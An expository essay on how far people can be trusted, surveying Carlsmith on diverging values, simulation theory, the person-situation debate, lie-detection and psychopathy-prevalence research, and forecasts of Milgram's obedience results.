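So far the danger has come from people who are cruel or become cruel. Carlsmith's *An even deeper atheism* (2024) extends the worry to ordinary differences between decent people. He points out that Yudkowsky's argument about slightly wrong values seems to count against humans as well as AI. Two sets of values can agree in all familiar cases and still disagree when someone searches a vast range of possibilities for the best outcome.

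Carlsmith borrows a comparison from the blogger Scott Alexander, who likened moral theories to train lines in the San Francisco Bay Area. The lines share a track from Balboa Park to West Oakland, so it makes no difference which one you take. After that, one goes to Richmond and another to Warm Springs, at opposite ends of the map. Similarly, nearly all moral theories approve of giving to charity and condemn stealing from the poor, and their followers get along well enough. Carlsmith gives the example of classical utilitarians, who want as much happiness and as little suffering as possible, and negative utilitarians, who care only about reducing suffering. The two groups might read the same blogs and support the same charities. But if they controlled the universe, classical utilitarians would fill it with bliss, while negative utilitarians would leave it empty.

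People also differ in more ordinary ways. Most care more about themselves, their families and their communities than about strangers, so even people with identical psychology can want incompatible things. If Bob and Sally are both complete egoists, Bob wants everything for Bob and Sally wants everything for Sally. Using oneself as a model can accurately predict such a person's behavior, but the prediction is that he will take everything.

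Carlsmith explores this view without accepting it. He thinks a great many humans would make a far better future than an AI that filled the universe with paperclips. He is less persuaded by the usual reason for optimism, that people would come to hold the same values if they thought for long enough. He calls this a "convenient" hypothesis that nobody has yet defended.

A reader replying in the thread offered a better reason. Two people don't need to want the same things if each also wants the other to get what they want. The reader wrote that the tails "don't come apart when they're tied together". A kind ruler who knew nothing about music could still leave musicians free to play. On this argument, concern for other people matters much more than similarity to them, and the reader admitted that it works only "if you pick the right human".

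Carlsmith concludes that humans never had a single shared set of values, and that we live together partly because no one can impose theirs on everybody else. We might or might not like what our neighbours would do as all-powerful dictators, and he says our present arrangements involve "a heavy dose of not having to find out". He doesn't think dividing power is enough by itself, because if all the powerful parties were indifferent to us, it would hardly matter how many there were.

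Taken to its limit, the distrust that Carlsmith describes would leave each person trusting only their present self. One of the replies in *I still endorse my Reducing Goodhart sequence* went further. The writer was not sure that unlimited power would be safe in anyone's hands, including their own, and did not know how to work out what to do with it except by talking with equals, whom an absolute ruler would not have.

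## The view that people are regular but commonly misread

Many social psychologists think that human behaviour follows fairly stable patterns, but that most of us misunderstand them. On this view, the woman who lent out her keys was right to expect her furniture to stay dry, but her neighbour's character probably had less to do with it than she supposed. This is more hopeful than Dai's view that people are safe only in a narrow range of situations, because someone who knows which way observers err can correct for it. It also implies that institutions such as courts and audits deserve some of the credit that people usually give to human nature.

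### Running one's own mind, or applying a theory

Yudkowsky's "empathic inference" is close to what philosophers call simulation theory. Robert Gordon and Jane Heal proposed its modern version in separate 1986 papers, and Alvin Goldman became an influential defender, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as Mental Simulation* (1997).

The rival account is called theory-theory. Its supporters think that people predict each other using mostly unspoken beliefs about minds, for example that someone who wants a newspaper and believes the corner shop sells it will go there. Stephen Stich and Shaun Nichols compared the two methods to predicting how an aeroplane will fly, which an engineer can do by calculating from aerodynamics or by building a model and testing it. Simulation theorists add that we don't have to build a model to predict people, because our own minds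 can serve as one.

Daniel Dennett objected that a person who pretends to be a suspension bridge in a high wind learns only what she already believes about bridges, and he saw no reason why pretending to be another person should be different. Heal and Goldman answered that people, unlike bridges, are similar enough to us that we can simulate them with our own minds. Frank Jackson then asked whether the assumption of similarity was itself a theory that the simulator had to hold. One reply is that simulation requires the similarity to exist but doesn't require anyone to believe in it.

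### The argument from error

Saxe (2005), in *Against simulation*, used people's mistakes to argue that they rely on a theory. In one example, an inner tube comes down a spiral water slide that ends a foot above the pool. Many people wrongly expect the tube to keep curving through the air, and almost nobody expects it to curve the other way. Someone testing a scale model would also make mistakes, but those would scatter around the right answer, so errors that all lean one way suggest a false belief about motion.

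Saxe found the same kind of lopsided error in predictions about minds. In one experiment, a four-year-old and an adult sit in front of a dish of red and green beads and a dish of yellow ones. A bead from the red and green dish goes into a bag, hidden from view. Only the child knows that it is green. When the experimenter asks what colour the adult thinks it is, most children say red. A child using her own mind as the model should say green if she forgot to set aside what she knew, or say that the adult doesn't know if she remembered. Saxe concluded that the children were applying a false rule that people who don't know something get it wrong.

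Adults make lopsided errors too. They usually overestimate how rational other people are, but they become too cynical when they suspect self-interest. Justin Kruger and Thomas Gilovich asked husbands and wives how responsible they were for good and bad events in their marriage, and to predict how their spouse would answer. People tended to claim similar responsibility for both kinds of event, but they expected their spouses to claim more of the good and less of the bad. Students who had never met the couples made even more cynical predictions.

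Defenders of simulation theory usually argue that the simulator's mind works properly but receives the wrong inputs. Saxe accepts this for some errors, such as assuming that other people know what we know. For the rest, she says, simulation theorists must explain why the inputs go wrong in one direction.

Short and Riggs (2016), in *Defending simulation theory against the argument from error*, think a person making a prediction is usually calm, so her simulation leaves out biases that the real situation would trigger. They explain the failure to foresee Milgram's results this way. They also discuss an experiment in which Lee Ross and colleagues told volunteers that they were unusually good or bad at telling real suicide notes from fakes, then admitted that the scores were invented. The volunteers went on believing the scores. Students who only heard about the experiment mostly failed to predict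 this, but observers who had watched through a one-way mirror went on believing the scores too. This shows that watching closely can trigger the bias, but not that it would have helped anyone predict it.

For the beads, Short and Riggs suggest that the child tells herself to ignore "green" while imagining the adult's view, and then can't bring herself to give it as an answer, which leaves red. This explanation is ingenious and might be true. The married couples are harder for them to explain. When Kruger and Gilovich asked the students to explain their predictions, 83 percent said they expected people to shade at least one of their answers to look good. That expectation sounds very much like a theory, although Short and Riggs warn that being able to describe a prediction as a rule doesn't prove that a rule produced it.

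They have a stronger case with the false consensus effect. Researchers asked students to walk around campus wearing a large sign that read "REPENT". Those who agreed thought 60 percent of their peers would agree too, and those who refused thought only 27 percent would. We should expect this difference if people predict others by starting from what they would do themselves.

Most philosophers and psychologists now think that people use both methods, and Saxe allows that beliefs about minds can help set up the simulation. The balance matters in practice because picturing the creditor in her neighbour's kitchen would help the woman only if her beliefs about how people respond to creditors are sound. If they are false, imagining the scene more fully may only make her more confident in the same mistake.

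### How much character predicts

In 1977 Lee Ross named the best-known of these false beliefs the fundamental attribution error. It is the tendency to explain what people do by their character and to underrate their situation. In a quiz experiment, Ross, Teresa Amabile and Julia Steinmetz randomly assigned volunteers to ask or answer questions. The questioners wrote hard general-knowledge questions on subjects of their own choosing, and the answerers missed most of them. Onlookers rated the questioners as much more knowledgeable, even though choosing the subjects had given them an advantage.

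The interest in situations goes back to Kurt Lewin, a refugee from Nazi Germany who had studied physics. Lewin thought that behaviour, like the movement of an object, depends on the forces around it, according to W. W. Norton's *The Power of the Situation*. Later psychologists measured how much character still mattered by using correlations, which run from 0, where a trait doesn't help predict behaviour, to 1, where it predicts behaviour perfectly. Walter Mischel claimed in 1968 that correlations between personality and behaviour seldom exceed .30, and Richard Nisbett later raised the limit to .40, according to W. W. Norton's *The Person-Situation Debate*.

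A correlation of .40 is more useful than it sounds. Suppose that, in a group of neighbours, half score high on a test of honesty and half would return a lost wallet. If the correlation between the two is .40, about 70 percent of the high scorers would return the wallet, compared with 30 percent of the low scorers. If it is .30, the figures are 65 and 35 percent.

Single acts predict each other less well. In the 1920s Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May gave thousands of schoolchildren chances to lie, cheat and steal, and found an average correlation of only .23 between one test of honesty and another. A child who copied answers in class might well not steal money. In *The Person and the Situation* (1991), Ross and Nisbett compared findings like this with people's guesses about how consistent others are, which implied a correlation of about .80. They thought people seem so consistent partly because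 we keep meeting them in the same roles, for example as neighbours.

The philosopher John Doris drew a more radical conclusion in *Lack of Character* (2002). He doubted that many people have broad traits such as honesty or compassion, though they may have narrow ones, such as honesty in exams. He advised people to rely less on their own virtue and to choose their situations more carefully. In his example, a married man whose wife is away should decline a flirtatious colleague's dinner invitation rather than count on staying faithful once he is there.

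One of Doris's favourite experiments failed to replicate when other psychologists repeated it in the 1970s. In the original, Alice Isen and Paula Levin left a dime in the coin return of some public telephones. Of the 16 callers who found a dime, 14 then helped a woman who dropped her papers, compared with 1 of the 25 who found nothing, a correlation of about .85.

David Funder and Daniel Ozer had already made a more general reply in 1983. They converted the results of several famous demonstrations of the power of situations into correlations. The effect of being in a hurry on whether people stopped to help a stranger was .39, and the effect of the number of bystanders was .38. Two of Milgram's variations gave .42 and .36. These are about as large as the correlations that Mischel and Nisbett had used to dismiss personality, so anyone who thinks .40 is too small to matter has to dismiss situations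 too. In *Evaluating Effect Size in Psychological Research* (2019), Funder and Ozer proposed treating .30 as a large effect.

Traits also predict better over many occasions than over one. If single honesty tests correlate at .23, then by the standard formula the average of nine tests should correlate with the average of another nine at

(9 × .23) ÷ (1 + 8 × .23) ≈ .73.

This is close to what people guess about single acts, so their mistake may be to expect one act to be as predictable as a long record of acts. A friend of twenty years is predictable in the kinds of situations where one has seen him over that time.

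This reply doesn't show that situations are unimportant, though. Funder and Ozer's figures measure the effect of changing one feature of an experiment, such as the number of bystanders. They leave out the effect of the conditions all the volunteers shared, which may matter more. But the figures undermine the idea that character is an illusion. Funder also complained that research on "error" dominated the study of social judgment and that other researchers were disproportionately likely to cite it. Psychologists who look for mistakes will find them, so the mistakes they collect can't be used to estimate how often people judge correctly.

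### Spotting liars, and why trust usually works

Krueger's case for trusting humans over AI relied partly on our feel for subtle cues, such as a liar's nervousness. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined results from 206 documents in which 24,483 people, without training or equipment, judged whether strangers were lying. They were right 54 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. They correctly identified 61 percent of true statements and 47 percent of lies.

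An impression this weak is very little evidence that someone is lying. People judge 47 percent of lies to be lies, but they also judge 39 percent of truths to be lies, so the judgment "he's lying" multiplies the odds by only about 1.2. If the woman starts with a 1 percent chance that her neighbour is a thief and then decides that his promise to behave is a lie, she should raise it to 1.2 percent. She might do better with someone she knew well, but Bond and DePaulo left out studies of people who already knew each other.

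They blame some of the errors on a stereotype. People around the world expect liars to fidget and avoid eye contact out of shame, but most liars see their own lies as minor and feel little shame. An honest person who badly needs to be believed may look more like the stereotype. This fits the idea that people have a false theory of minds. But *Why do lie-catchers fail?* (2011), a set of four meta-analyses, found that a bigger problem than the false stereotype is that liars don't behave very differently from honest people. A better theory of lying would therefore help only a little.

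Levine, a communication researcher, uses truth-default theory to explain how people get along despite being so bad at spotting lies. People believe what others tell them unless something triggers suspicion, such as an obvious motive to lie, and most of the time the possibility of a lie doesn't occur to them. Levine at first thought this was lazy thinking, but later decided it was a sensible habit because most people are honest most of the time.

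The arithmetic supports him. Overall accuracy is the average of accuracy on truths and accuracy on lies, weighted by how common each is. Suppose 95 percent of statements are true. Someone who believes everything is right 95 percent of the time, while someone who judges each statement as well as Bond and DePaulo's volunteers did is right about 60 percent of the time. But the believer never catches a liar, which does little harm when the lies are about liking a haircut but a great deal if a single lie can make her lose her house. Studies reviewed in *Distrusting minds, skeptical judgments?* found that less trusting people believe less of what they hear but are no better at telling lies from truths.

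Levine also claims that a small number of people tell most of the lies. In a survey of 1,000 American adults, about 60 percent said they had told no lies in the past 24 hours, and 5.3 percent of respondents told half of all the lies. Daiku, Serota and Levine (2021), in *A few prolific liars in Japan*, found a similar pattern among 305 students. The students averaged almost three lies a day, but 37 percent reported none, and the 11 percent who reported six or more told 59 percent of the lies. Those who lied more tended to say they felt less guilt.

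These figures are self-reported, and people who lie often may also lie about how often they do it. Even if the figures are accurate, they don't sort people into liars and honest people, since about 96 percent of the Japanese students had lied within the past month. Levine thinks nearly everyone tells the truth when it suits their purposes and becomes likely to lie when it doesn't. The woman's neighbour may have an excellent record because honesty has never done him much harm.

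Outside the laboratory, people mostly discover lies afterwards, through evidence or a confession. *Appellant's Second Supplemental Brief* (Targow, 2020) bases part of a California murder appeal on this. The trial judge had made the defence delay its opening statement until the prosecution had finished, so jurors heard an important witness deny knowing the killers without knowing that the defence expected to show she had kept company with one of them. Targow, the lawyer, argued that the jurors had no reason to doubt her as she testified, and that watching her face was no substitute for having that information. American courts nevertheless tell jurors to consider a witness's demeanour.

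### Governing as if officials were knaves

Checking someone's word against the facts takes records, time and often the power to demand answers. Most people can't do this themselves, so they leave it to auditors, courts and the press. A bank's customers don't need to judge the cashier's character if someone else counts the till every night.

David Hume recommended a similar approach to government in an essay of the 1740s on the independence of Parliament. Anyone designing a constitution, he wrote, should start from the maxim that "every man ought to be supposed a knave". He thought it strange that this could be true in politics when it was false in fact. He attributed the difference to people being more honest in private life than in public. Concern for reputation restrains a man acting alone, but a member of a party can count on his own side's approval for whatever helps the party. Hume therefore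 thought ordinary decency was real but a poor guide to what the same people would do in a faction.

Treating people as knaves can make them behave worse. When six day-care centres in Haifa began to fine parents who collected their children late, more parents came late, apparently because they now saw lateness as something they could pay for. Lateness didn't fall back to its old level when the fines ended. A constitution that relied only on suspicion might likewise reduce some of the goodwill it needs to work.

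James Madison tried to allow for both the bad and the good in human nature. "If men were angels, no government would be necessary," he wrote in *Federalist* No. 51 (1788), but in No. 55 he argued that people also have qualities that deserve some confidence, and that republican government depends on these qualities more than any other kind does. His plan was to divide power among branches of government and give the people in each branch a personal interest in defending it. For this he needed to know something about people in general, but he didn't have to judge whether any particular senator was honest, as long as most senators would hate to lose power to a president.

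## How many people lack the feelings that others assume?

Madison's plan could work whether or not a particular senator had a conscience. The woman who lent her neighbour her keys has less protection, because nobody is watching him once he is inside her house. She relies partly on his feeling bad about robbing her, so it matters to her how many people would feel nothing. Most of the evidence comes from research on psychopathy, where experts disagree about how many such people there are and, increasingly, about whether any exist.

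### From Cleckley's psychopath to Hare's checklist

The modern picture of a psychopath comes from the psychiatrist Hervey Cleckley, who in the 1940s described someone who seems sane, intelligent and charming, but feels no remorse or shame, has only shallow emotions and can't love anyone. According to *Prevalence of Psychopathy in the General Adult Population* (Sanz-García, Gesteira and colleagues, 2021), Cleckley thought that many criminals were not psychopaths, and that a psychopath might never commit a crime but would probably lie, think only of himself and fail to follow any plan for his life.

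Robert Hare, who drew heavily on Cleckley's work, published the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised (PCL-R) in 1991. A trained rater interviews the person, reads their files and scores each of 20 items 0 for no evidence of the trait, 1 for some evidence or 2 for pervasive evidence, so the total runs from 0 to 40. Researchers usually count a score of 30 or more as psychopathy, though some use 25 for a milder form. A 12-item screening version doesn't require files, and its usual cut-off is 18 out of 24.

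Hare developed the checklist with prisoners, and it gives crime more weight than Cleckley did. Separate items cover juvenile delinquency, breaking the terms of parole and committing many kinds of crime. Only four items deal with remorse, empathy, shallow emotion and refusing to accept responsibility. Together they are worth 8 of the 40 points, so in principle a man with an ordinary conscience could score 32. But high scorers tend to have the personality traits as well as the criminal record. *Cortical Structure in Relation to Empathy and Psychopathy in 800 Incarcerated Men* (Radecki, Maurer and colleagues, 2026) covers 804 American prisoners, of whom 178 scored 30 or more. All 178 had at least half of the points available for manipulative and unemotional traits.

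### What seems to be missing

Psychopaths seem to know the moral rules. *False-Positives in Psychopathy Assessment* (Rasmus Rosenberg Larsen, 2018) cites a meta-analysis by Marshall and colleagues that found little support for the idea that psychopaths have trouble grasping moral values. So the woman couldn't tell if her neighbour is a psychopath by asking him whether burglary is wrong, because he would give the right answer in either case.

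The evidence on fear is less clear. According to one theory, psychopaths react weakly to threats, so they never learned from punishment what most children do. Researchers have looked for these weak reactions by measuring sweating, heart rate and startle responses, with mixed results, according to forensic psychologist Ava Green in *Why we may be looking at psychopathy all wrong*. Eisenbarth, Carrington and colleagues (2025) note in *Comparing the relationship between emotional responsiveness and psychopathy across assessment types* that systematic reviews found no difference between psychopaths and other people in how much fear they feel. Their own meta-analysis found no link between psychopathy scores and results on emotional tasks, such as sorting emotions into categories. But it included only eight studies, because each had to measure psychopathy by both clinical rating and questionnaire.

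The University of Groningen's *People with psychopathy can empathize with others* (2013) describes an experiment in which Harma Meffert and colleagues scanned the brains of patients with psychopathy. The patients first watched films of two people touching hands in a loving, dismissive, painful or neutral way. The researchers then asked them to watch the films again and empathise with the people on screen. Finally, a researcher touched the patients' own hands in similar ways, to find the brain regions that each patient used to process such contact.

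During the first viewing, the patients showed less activity than a control group in regions involved in movement, emotion and touch. When the researchers asked them to empathise, the difference almost disappeared. The researchers concluded that the patients could empathise but did so less automatically. They thought this combination might help a psychopath be charming while seducing someone and ruthless while hurting them.

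If so, it weakens Yudkowsky and Soares's idea that people are kind partly because they can't help imagining being someone else. Meffert's patients apparently could avoid imagining this, and did until someone asked them to imagine it.

*Cognitive Empathy in Subtypes of Antisocial Individuals*, a review of related experiments, calls this reading somewhat speculative because it rests only on brain activity. A man whose brain responds to a film of someone in pain may still not care about that person. Another experiment from the same year also conflicts with this reading. In *An fMRI study of affective perspective taking in individuals with psychopathy*, Decety, Chen and colleagues (2013) showed 121 prisoners pictures of injuries and asked them to imagine the injury happening to themselves or to someone else. They concluded that imagining another person in pain does not evoke empathy in psychopaths.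 Different instructions might explain the conflict, since someone can picture a stranger's crushed finger without trying to feel what the stranger feels. Deming (2020) found a narrower gap, with weaker brain responses in people with psychopathy when they took the perspective of someone who was afraid.

Guilt matters most to the woman with the keys, but it is hard to test because researchers can't make someone betray a friend as easily as they can show him a picture of a wound. Raters have to judge guilt largely from a person's files and what he says about his past, and a clever person can learn to express remorse he doesn't feel.

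### Counting psychopaths

Sanz-García and colleagues combined 15 studies of 11,497 adults outside prisons and clinics. They estimated that 4.5 percent were psychopaths, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.6 to 7.9 percent. Rates in individual samples ranged from 0 to 21 percent. The estimate was 1.2 percent across studies that used the PCL-R or its screening version, and 5.4 percent across studies that used other methods.

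The 1.2 percent estimate, which many writers now quote, rests on only about 1,600 people: 638 residents of private homes in Britain, 514 American adults, 203 American managers and executives, and 224 Canadian men. The Canadian sample left out anyone with antisocial personality disorder, a diagnosis that overlaps heavily with psychopathy. The estimate's confidence interval runs from zero to 3.7 percent (about one person in 27).

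The combined rate also varied by type of sample. It was 1.9 percent in samples of the general community, which include the British household survey and 2,036 residents of a Swedish town whom psychiatrists assessed in 1972. It was 8.1 percent among university students and 12.9 percent in three samples from businesses and other organisations. In the studies that reported the sexes separately, the rate was 7.9 percent for men and 2.9 percent for women. The community figure seems the best guide to a neighbour one knows nothing about, perhaps raised a little if the neighbour is a man.

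Psychopaths are far more common in prison. In the North American samples that Hare's manual uses as its standard, 15.7 percent of male prisoners and 10.3 percent of female prisoners scored 30 or more on the checklist. In a meta-analysis of people who had committed homicide, the figure was 27.8 percent. The checklist exaggerates the contrast with the general population, because the crimes that put people in prison also raise their scores.

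### Why the figures differ so much

Some of the difference comes from where researchers set the cutoff. In three of the studies, people counted as psychopaths if they scored more than two standard deviations above the average on a questionnaire. If scores follow a bell curve, about 2.3 percent of any population will score that high, however honest or dishonest its members are, as long as the average comes from the same population. Another study used one and a half standard deviations, which gives 6.7 percent. These figures show how unusual someone is, but they can't show how many people feel too little guilt to be trusted.

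The questionnaires also don't measure quite the same thing as Hare's checklist. Eisenbarth and colleagues cite work in which people's own answers about the core emotional and interpersonal traits shared less than 3 percent of their variance with clinical ratings of those traits, a correlation of about .17. The two methods match more closely on impulsive and antisocial behaviour, which is easier to see and to admit. The questionnaires also differ from one another, with correlations between total scores ranging from .19 to .79.

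Questionnaires also rely on people who may be skilled liars to report their own dishonesty. Participants with psychopathic traits have been better than others at faking good scores. Faking should make questionnaires miss psychopaths, but questionnaires produce the higher rates, so loose definitions probably have a larger effect. Two of the student studies, for example, counted anyone who scored 3 or more on at least 8 of 16 items. All the student studies used questionnaires, so it is hard to tell whether students are more psychopathic or just met an easier standard.

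*Prevalence of psychopathy in a community sample of Spanish adults* (Sanz-García, Peña Fernández and colleagues, 2022) compared six rival definitions of psychopathy by applying them all to the results of one standard personality test, taken by 682 adults. The rates were low under all six.

### Whether anyone notices

Green writes that nearly everybody seems to suspect an ex, a boss, a neighbour or a relative of psychopathic traits. If the true rate is 1 or 2 percent, most of these suspicions are probably wrong. Overlooking a real psychopath is a more serious mistake, and there is some evidence that even professionals with files can do worse than chance.

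*Crime Profiles and Conditional Release Performance of Psychopathic and Non-Psychopathic Sexual Offenders* (Porter, Ten Brinke and Wilson, 2009) studied offenders in Canada's federal prisons. Psychopathic offenders were 2.5 times as likely as the others to be granted conditional release when they applied. Porter and colleagues had predicted this because they expected such men to put on a convincing act.

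A hypothetical example shows how badly this can distort a decision. Suppose 100 prisoners apply for release and 20 of them are psychopaths. The board releases 16 of the 80 others, or 20 percent, and 10 of the 20 psychopaths, or 50 percent. Psychopaths make up 10 of the 26 prisoners released, or 38 percent. If the board had chosen at random, the figure would have been about 20 percent. The study can't prove that charm was the cause, since the two groups may have differed in other ways that boards cared about, but it gives people reason to doubt that an interview protects them.

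Parole boards can also use the checklist itself. LAist reported that Robert Dixon took the test in 2009, ahead of his parole hearing, after 26 years in a California prison. The state requires a psychologist to assess whether prisoners serving life sentences are still dangerous. The board therefore relies less on its own impressions and more on the psychologist's, which can also be unreliable. When two people on Radecki's research team independently rated about a tenth of its interviews, their agreement was excellent. But Palo Alto University's *When Does a Man Become a Monster?* summarises a review which found that clinicians outside research have trouble reliably scoring lack of remorse and lack of empathy, the traits that the woman most needs to know about.

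Dolan (2026), in *Psychopathic traits are linked to a lack of physical and emotional connection*, reports on an experiment with face-to-face conversations. People with psychopathic traits could identify what others felt but seemed to share those feelings less. A person talking to them might still sense that a response was missing, but strangers are so poor at spotting lies that it would be unwise to rely on this.

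### Larsen's case against the diagnosis

Larsen's *Psychopathy Unmasked* (2025) reviews research published between 1980 and 2024 on whether psychopaths are unusually dangerous, untreatable, unfeeling, morally impaired or abnormal in the brain. He concludes that the common claims are either poorly supported or false. He also says that researchers have never documented one clear case of a person who fits the whole description, and he thinks such a person may not exist. He calls psychopathy a "zombie idea" because researchers find it so appealing that they keep reviving it after the evidence has refuted it. He wants courts and prisons to stop using the diagnosis, which can keep people from getting parole and has helped prosecutors argue for death sentences.

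Larsen's most direct challenge comes from the evidence on empathy. He and three colleagues collected 66 studies in which 5,711 people had taken a version of Hare's checklist and a test of empathy or of recognising emotions. Of 1,672 results, 89 percent showed no statistically significant effect.

That tally is less decisive than it sounds. If psychopathy had no connection with empathy, about 5 percent of the results should have been significant by chance, but 11 percent were. The studies had about 87 participants on average, and a study of that size would miss a true correlation of .20 more than half the time. The tally also counts every nonsignificant result as no effect, so it can hide many weak results that point the same way. On the other hand, the studies with more statistical power should have detected a real effect more often, but they reported significant results less often. Larsen's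 team attributes many of the positive results to researchers' freedom to try several analyses. The tally is therefore good evidence against a large and obvious lack of empathy on these tests, but weak evidence against a small one.

Other recent work does find a difference. In Radecki's study, prisoners who scored 30 or more reported less sympathy for unfortunate people than those who scored 20 or less. *Cold hearts and dark minds*, a 2025 meta-analysis, found a correlation of -.347 between psychopathy and sharing other people's feelings. A correlation of that size would put about 33 percent of high scorers and 67 percent of low scorers in the more empathic half of a group. Results for understanding other people's feelings varied greatly between studies.

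Much of this evidence is self-reported. People who say on one questionnaire that they care little about others will probably say so on the next, so their scores will correlate whether or not they are right about themselves. In Radecki's study, trained raters scored psychopathy, but they had interviewed the same men. Radecki and colleagues acknowledge that self-reported empathy may not match empathy in practice. The case for missing feelings is therefore stronger in what people say about themselves than in how they perform on tests.

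Green replies that the tests are too narrow. Many have people name the emotion in a photograph, which a con man should be able to do. Someone may also have basic empathy and switch it off when it gets in the way, and a laboratory task with nothing at stake would not reveal that. *Facial emotion recognition, empathy & psychopathic traits*, a 2026 study, cites a review that found 43 definitions of empathy, which leaves plenty of room for confusion. Green's point is fair, but no empathy test could count against the diagnosis if psychopaths who fail confirm the theory and those who pass are said to be only switching their empathy on. Her argument needs to be tested in experiments where participants must give something up to help someone.

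Lockwood (2016), in *The anatomy of empathy*, reports that some children with serious behaviour problems are also callous and lack guilt, and that these problems generally mirror those of adult psychopaths. Breaking parole adds to an adult's score on the psychopathy checklist, but these children are too young to have done so. The whole pattern is therefore less likely to be a by-product of a checklist designed for prisoners.

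Larsen's claims about the brain are better supported. *The Neuroscience of Psychopathy Has a Spin Problem* describes how he and colleagues checked 38 studies of brain structure and found that 64 percent of the 791 results were null.

Review articles gave a very different impression. On average, only 9 percent of the results they reported were null, and 19 of the 45 reviews reported no null results at all. Of the original results, 36 percent were significant, far more than chance would produce, but they often point in opposite directions. Many researchers expected to find an underactive amygdala, a region involved in fear, but *Functional neural correlates of psychopathy*, a meta-analysis of brain scans, found more activity there overall. Radecki and colleagues expected less brain tissue in psychopaths but found a larger cortical surface. In the men they had set aside for testing, surface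 area explained about 8 percent of the variation in manipulative and unemotional traits and was unrelated to empathy scores.

If Larsen is right, the people we call psychopaths have ordinary feelings. The essayist Jeannette Cooperman (2026), in *Time to Turn Psychopathy Over to AI?*, points out that this would be more disturbing, because it would mean that people who do terrible things know what their victims feel and do them anyway. The woman could no longer blame a burglar's behaviour on missing feelings, and would have to accept that a man with much the same feelings as hers might still empty her house.

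### A separate group or one end of a range?

Larsen and Green disagree about whether to keep the diagnosis, but neither describes a separate group of people without feelings. Larsen doubts that anyone has found a person without feelings, and Green thinks the traits vary by degree across the whole population. Sanz-García and colleagues also think the evidence generally favours a continuum, with psychopathy as an extreme form of normal personality.

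Tooby and Cosmides' work left open the possibility that a genetic switch turns some people into cheats, or that a rare mutation knocks out guilt. In either case, we might expect two distinct groups of people. Researchers have used statistical methods designed to detect such a divide, and the results favour a continuum. They aren't conclusive, because imprecise ratings could blur a real boundary, but they fit better with a shared capacity for guilt and sympathy that is set very low in some people. Meffert's finding that her patients could empathise on request also fits this explanation better.

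If psychopathic traits lie on a continuum, prevalence figures leave out the people who fall just short of the cut-off. Suppose the traits follow a bell curve and the cut-off picks out the top 1.2 percent. Another 5.5 percent would then lie between the cut-off and one and a half standard deviations above the average, which is four or five people for every psychopath. Real scores may not follow a bell curve, so the exact ratio means little, but people just below the cut-off are unlikely to be much safer to trust with a key than people just above it.

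The extreme cases therefore seem to be rare, at perhaps 1 or 2 percent of the general community, but concern for others also varies across the wider population, and most of that variation is hidden. The woman can reasonably assume that her neighbour is capable of some guilt, but her own guilt is a poor guide to how much he feels or how readily he feels it without prompting.

Finding every psychopath would not remove most of the danger either. In the homicide studies that Sanz-García and colleagues cite, about 72 percent of the killers scored below the psychopathy cutoff of 30. Many of them could presumably feel guilt but killed anyway.

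## Could people have predicted the Milgram results?

People with an ordinary conscience also do serious harm, sometimes just because somebody in charge asks them to. The best-known evidence comes from the obedience experiments that the psychologist Stanley Milgram ran at Yale in the early 1960s. Milgram also asked students and psychiatrists to predict what his volunteers would do, and nearly all their predictions were badly wrong. Whether this proves that we don't understand one another, as psychologists often say it does, depends on what the forecasters got wrong.

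### Forty men and thirty switches

Milgram's *Behavioral Study of Obedience* (1963) begins with the Nazi death camps, which could only run because so many people followed orders. For his first experiment, Milgram recruited 40 men from around New Haven, including postal clerks, teachers, salesmen and labourers. Each was paid $4.50 for turning up and could keep it whatever happened. At the laboratory, each volunteer met a stern experimenter in a grey coat and a mild-mannered man of 47 who seemed to be another volunteer. The experimenter was actually a biology teacher and the other man an accountant, both playing parts for Milgram. The volunteer and the accountant drew slips of paper to decide who would be the "teacher" and who the "learner", but both slips said "Teacher", so the volunteer always got that job.

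The experimenter strapped the learner into a chair in the next room, attached an electrode to his wrist, and said the shocks could be extremely painful but would cause no permanent tissue damage. The teacher felt a real 45-volt shock as a sample, then sat down at a machine with 30 switches, which ran from 15 to 450 volts in steps of 15. The labels went from "Slight Shock" up to "Danger: Severe Shock", and the last two switches were marked only "XXX". The teacher read out pairs of words and tested whether the learner remembered them. For each wrong answer, he had to give a shock one switch higher than the last. The learner, who received no shocks, gave about three wrong answers for every right one.

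In this version the learner made no complaint until 300 volts, when he pounded on the wall and stopped answering. The experimenter told the teacher to treat silence as a wrong answer and carry on. The learner pounded again at 315 volts, and the teacher heard nothing more from him. Whenever the teacher balked, the experimenter had four prods, which he used in order. He began with "Please continue", then said that the experiment required the teacher to continue, then that continuing was absolutely essential, and finally, "You have no other choice, you must go on." If the teacher still refused, the session ended.

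Of the 40 men, 26 went all the way to 450 volts. Nobody stopped before 300 volts, but this is less remarkable than it sounds because the learner had not yet protested. Five men refused to continue after he first pounded on the wall, four after he pounded again at 315 volts, and five more between 330 and 375 volts. The men's behavior after 315 volts is harder to excuse. The learner had gone silent by then, yet 26 of the 31 men who gave him another shock continued to the end.

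Many participants sweated, trembled, stuttered or dug their fingernails into their skin, and 14 of the 40 had fits of nervous laughter. An observer described a confident businessman who became a "twitching, stuttering wreck" within 20 minutes. At one point he muttered, "Oh God, let's stop it", but he obeyed to the end.

### What the forecasters expected

Milgram gave 14 Yale seniors, all psychology majors, a detailed description of the experiment and asked how 100 Americans of various ages and occupations would behave. The most pessimistic student thought 3 of them would go to 450 volts, and the average guess was 1.2. *The Milgram Paradigm After 35 Years* (Blass, 1999) reports that a group of 40 psychiatrists predicted 0.125 percent, or one person in 800. Milgram wrote to a colleague that the psychiatrists had been very sure of themselves and wrong by a factor of 500, and that a group of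 charwomen would have done as well. Chance can't explain errors this large, because if the students had been right, a group of 40 men would most likely have included none who were fully obedient.

Milgram thought the forecasters might have been too remote from the situation, and that its details were hard to convey. But colleagues who watched through one-way mirrors knew all the details, and they also expected less obedience than they saw. Their surprise is compatible with Short and Riggs's suggestion, which resembles Milgram's, that a calm person's simulation leaves out what pressure does to people. The experimenter was not telling the colleagues to go on.

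Later forecasters did better. Don Mixon read people the description of the method from Milgram's article and asked how 100 American men would behave. On average, women predicted that about 34 would obey fully, and men predicted 44. Günter Bierbrauer's volunteers watched or acted out a session that ended in full obedience, yet their estimates of how many people would obey fully averaged only 11.5 percent.

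Blass reports two other figures that are easy to misread. In one experiment, 27 percent of the forecasters thought the teacher would continue to the end, and in another, 23.9 percent of Canadian officer candidates predicted full obedience by other Canadians. These are percentages of forecasters, not the rates of obedience they expected. Someone who thinks 40 percent of people would obey should still predict that a typical person would not. But the typical person in Milgram's experiment did obey, so about three quarters of these forecasters were wrong too.

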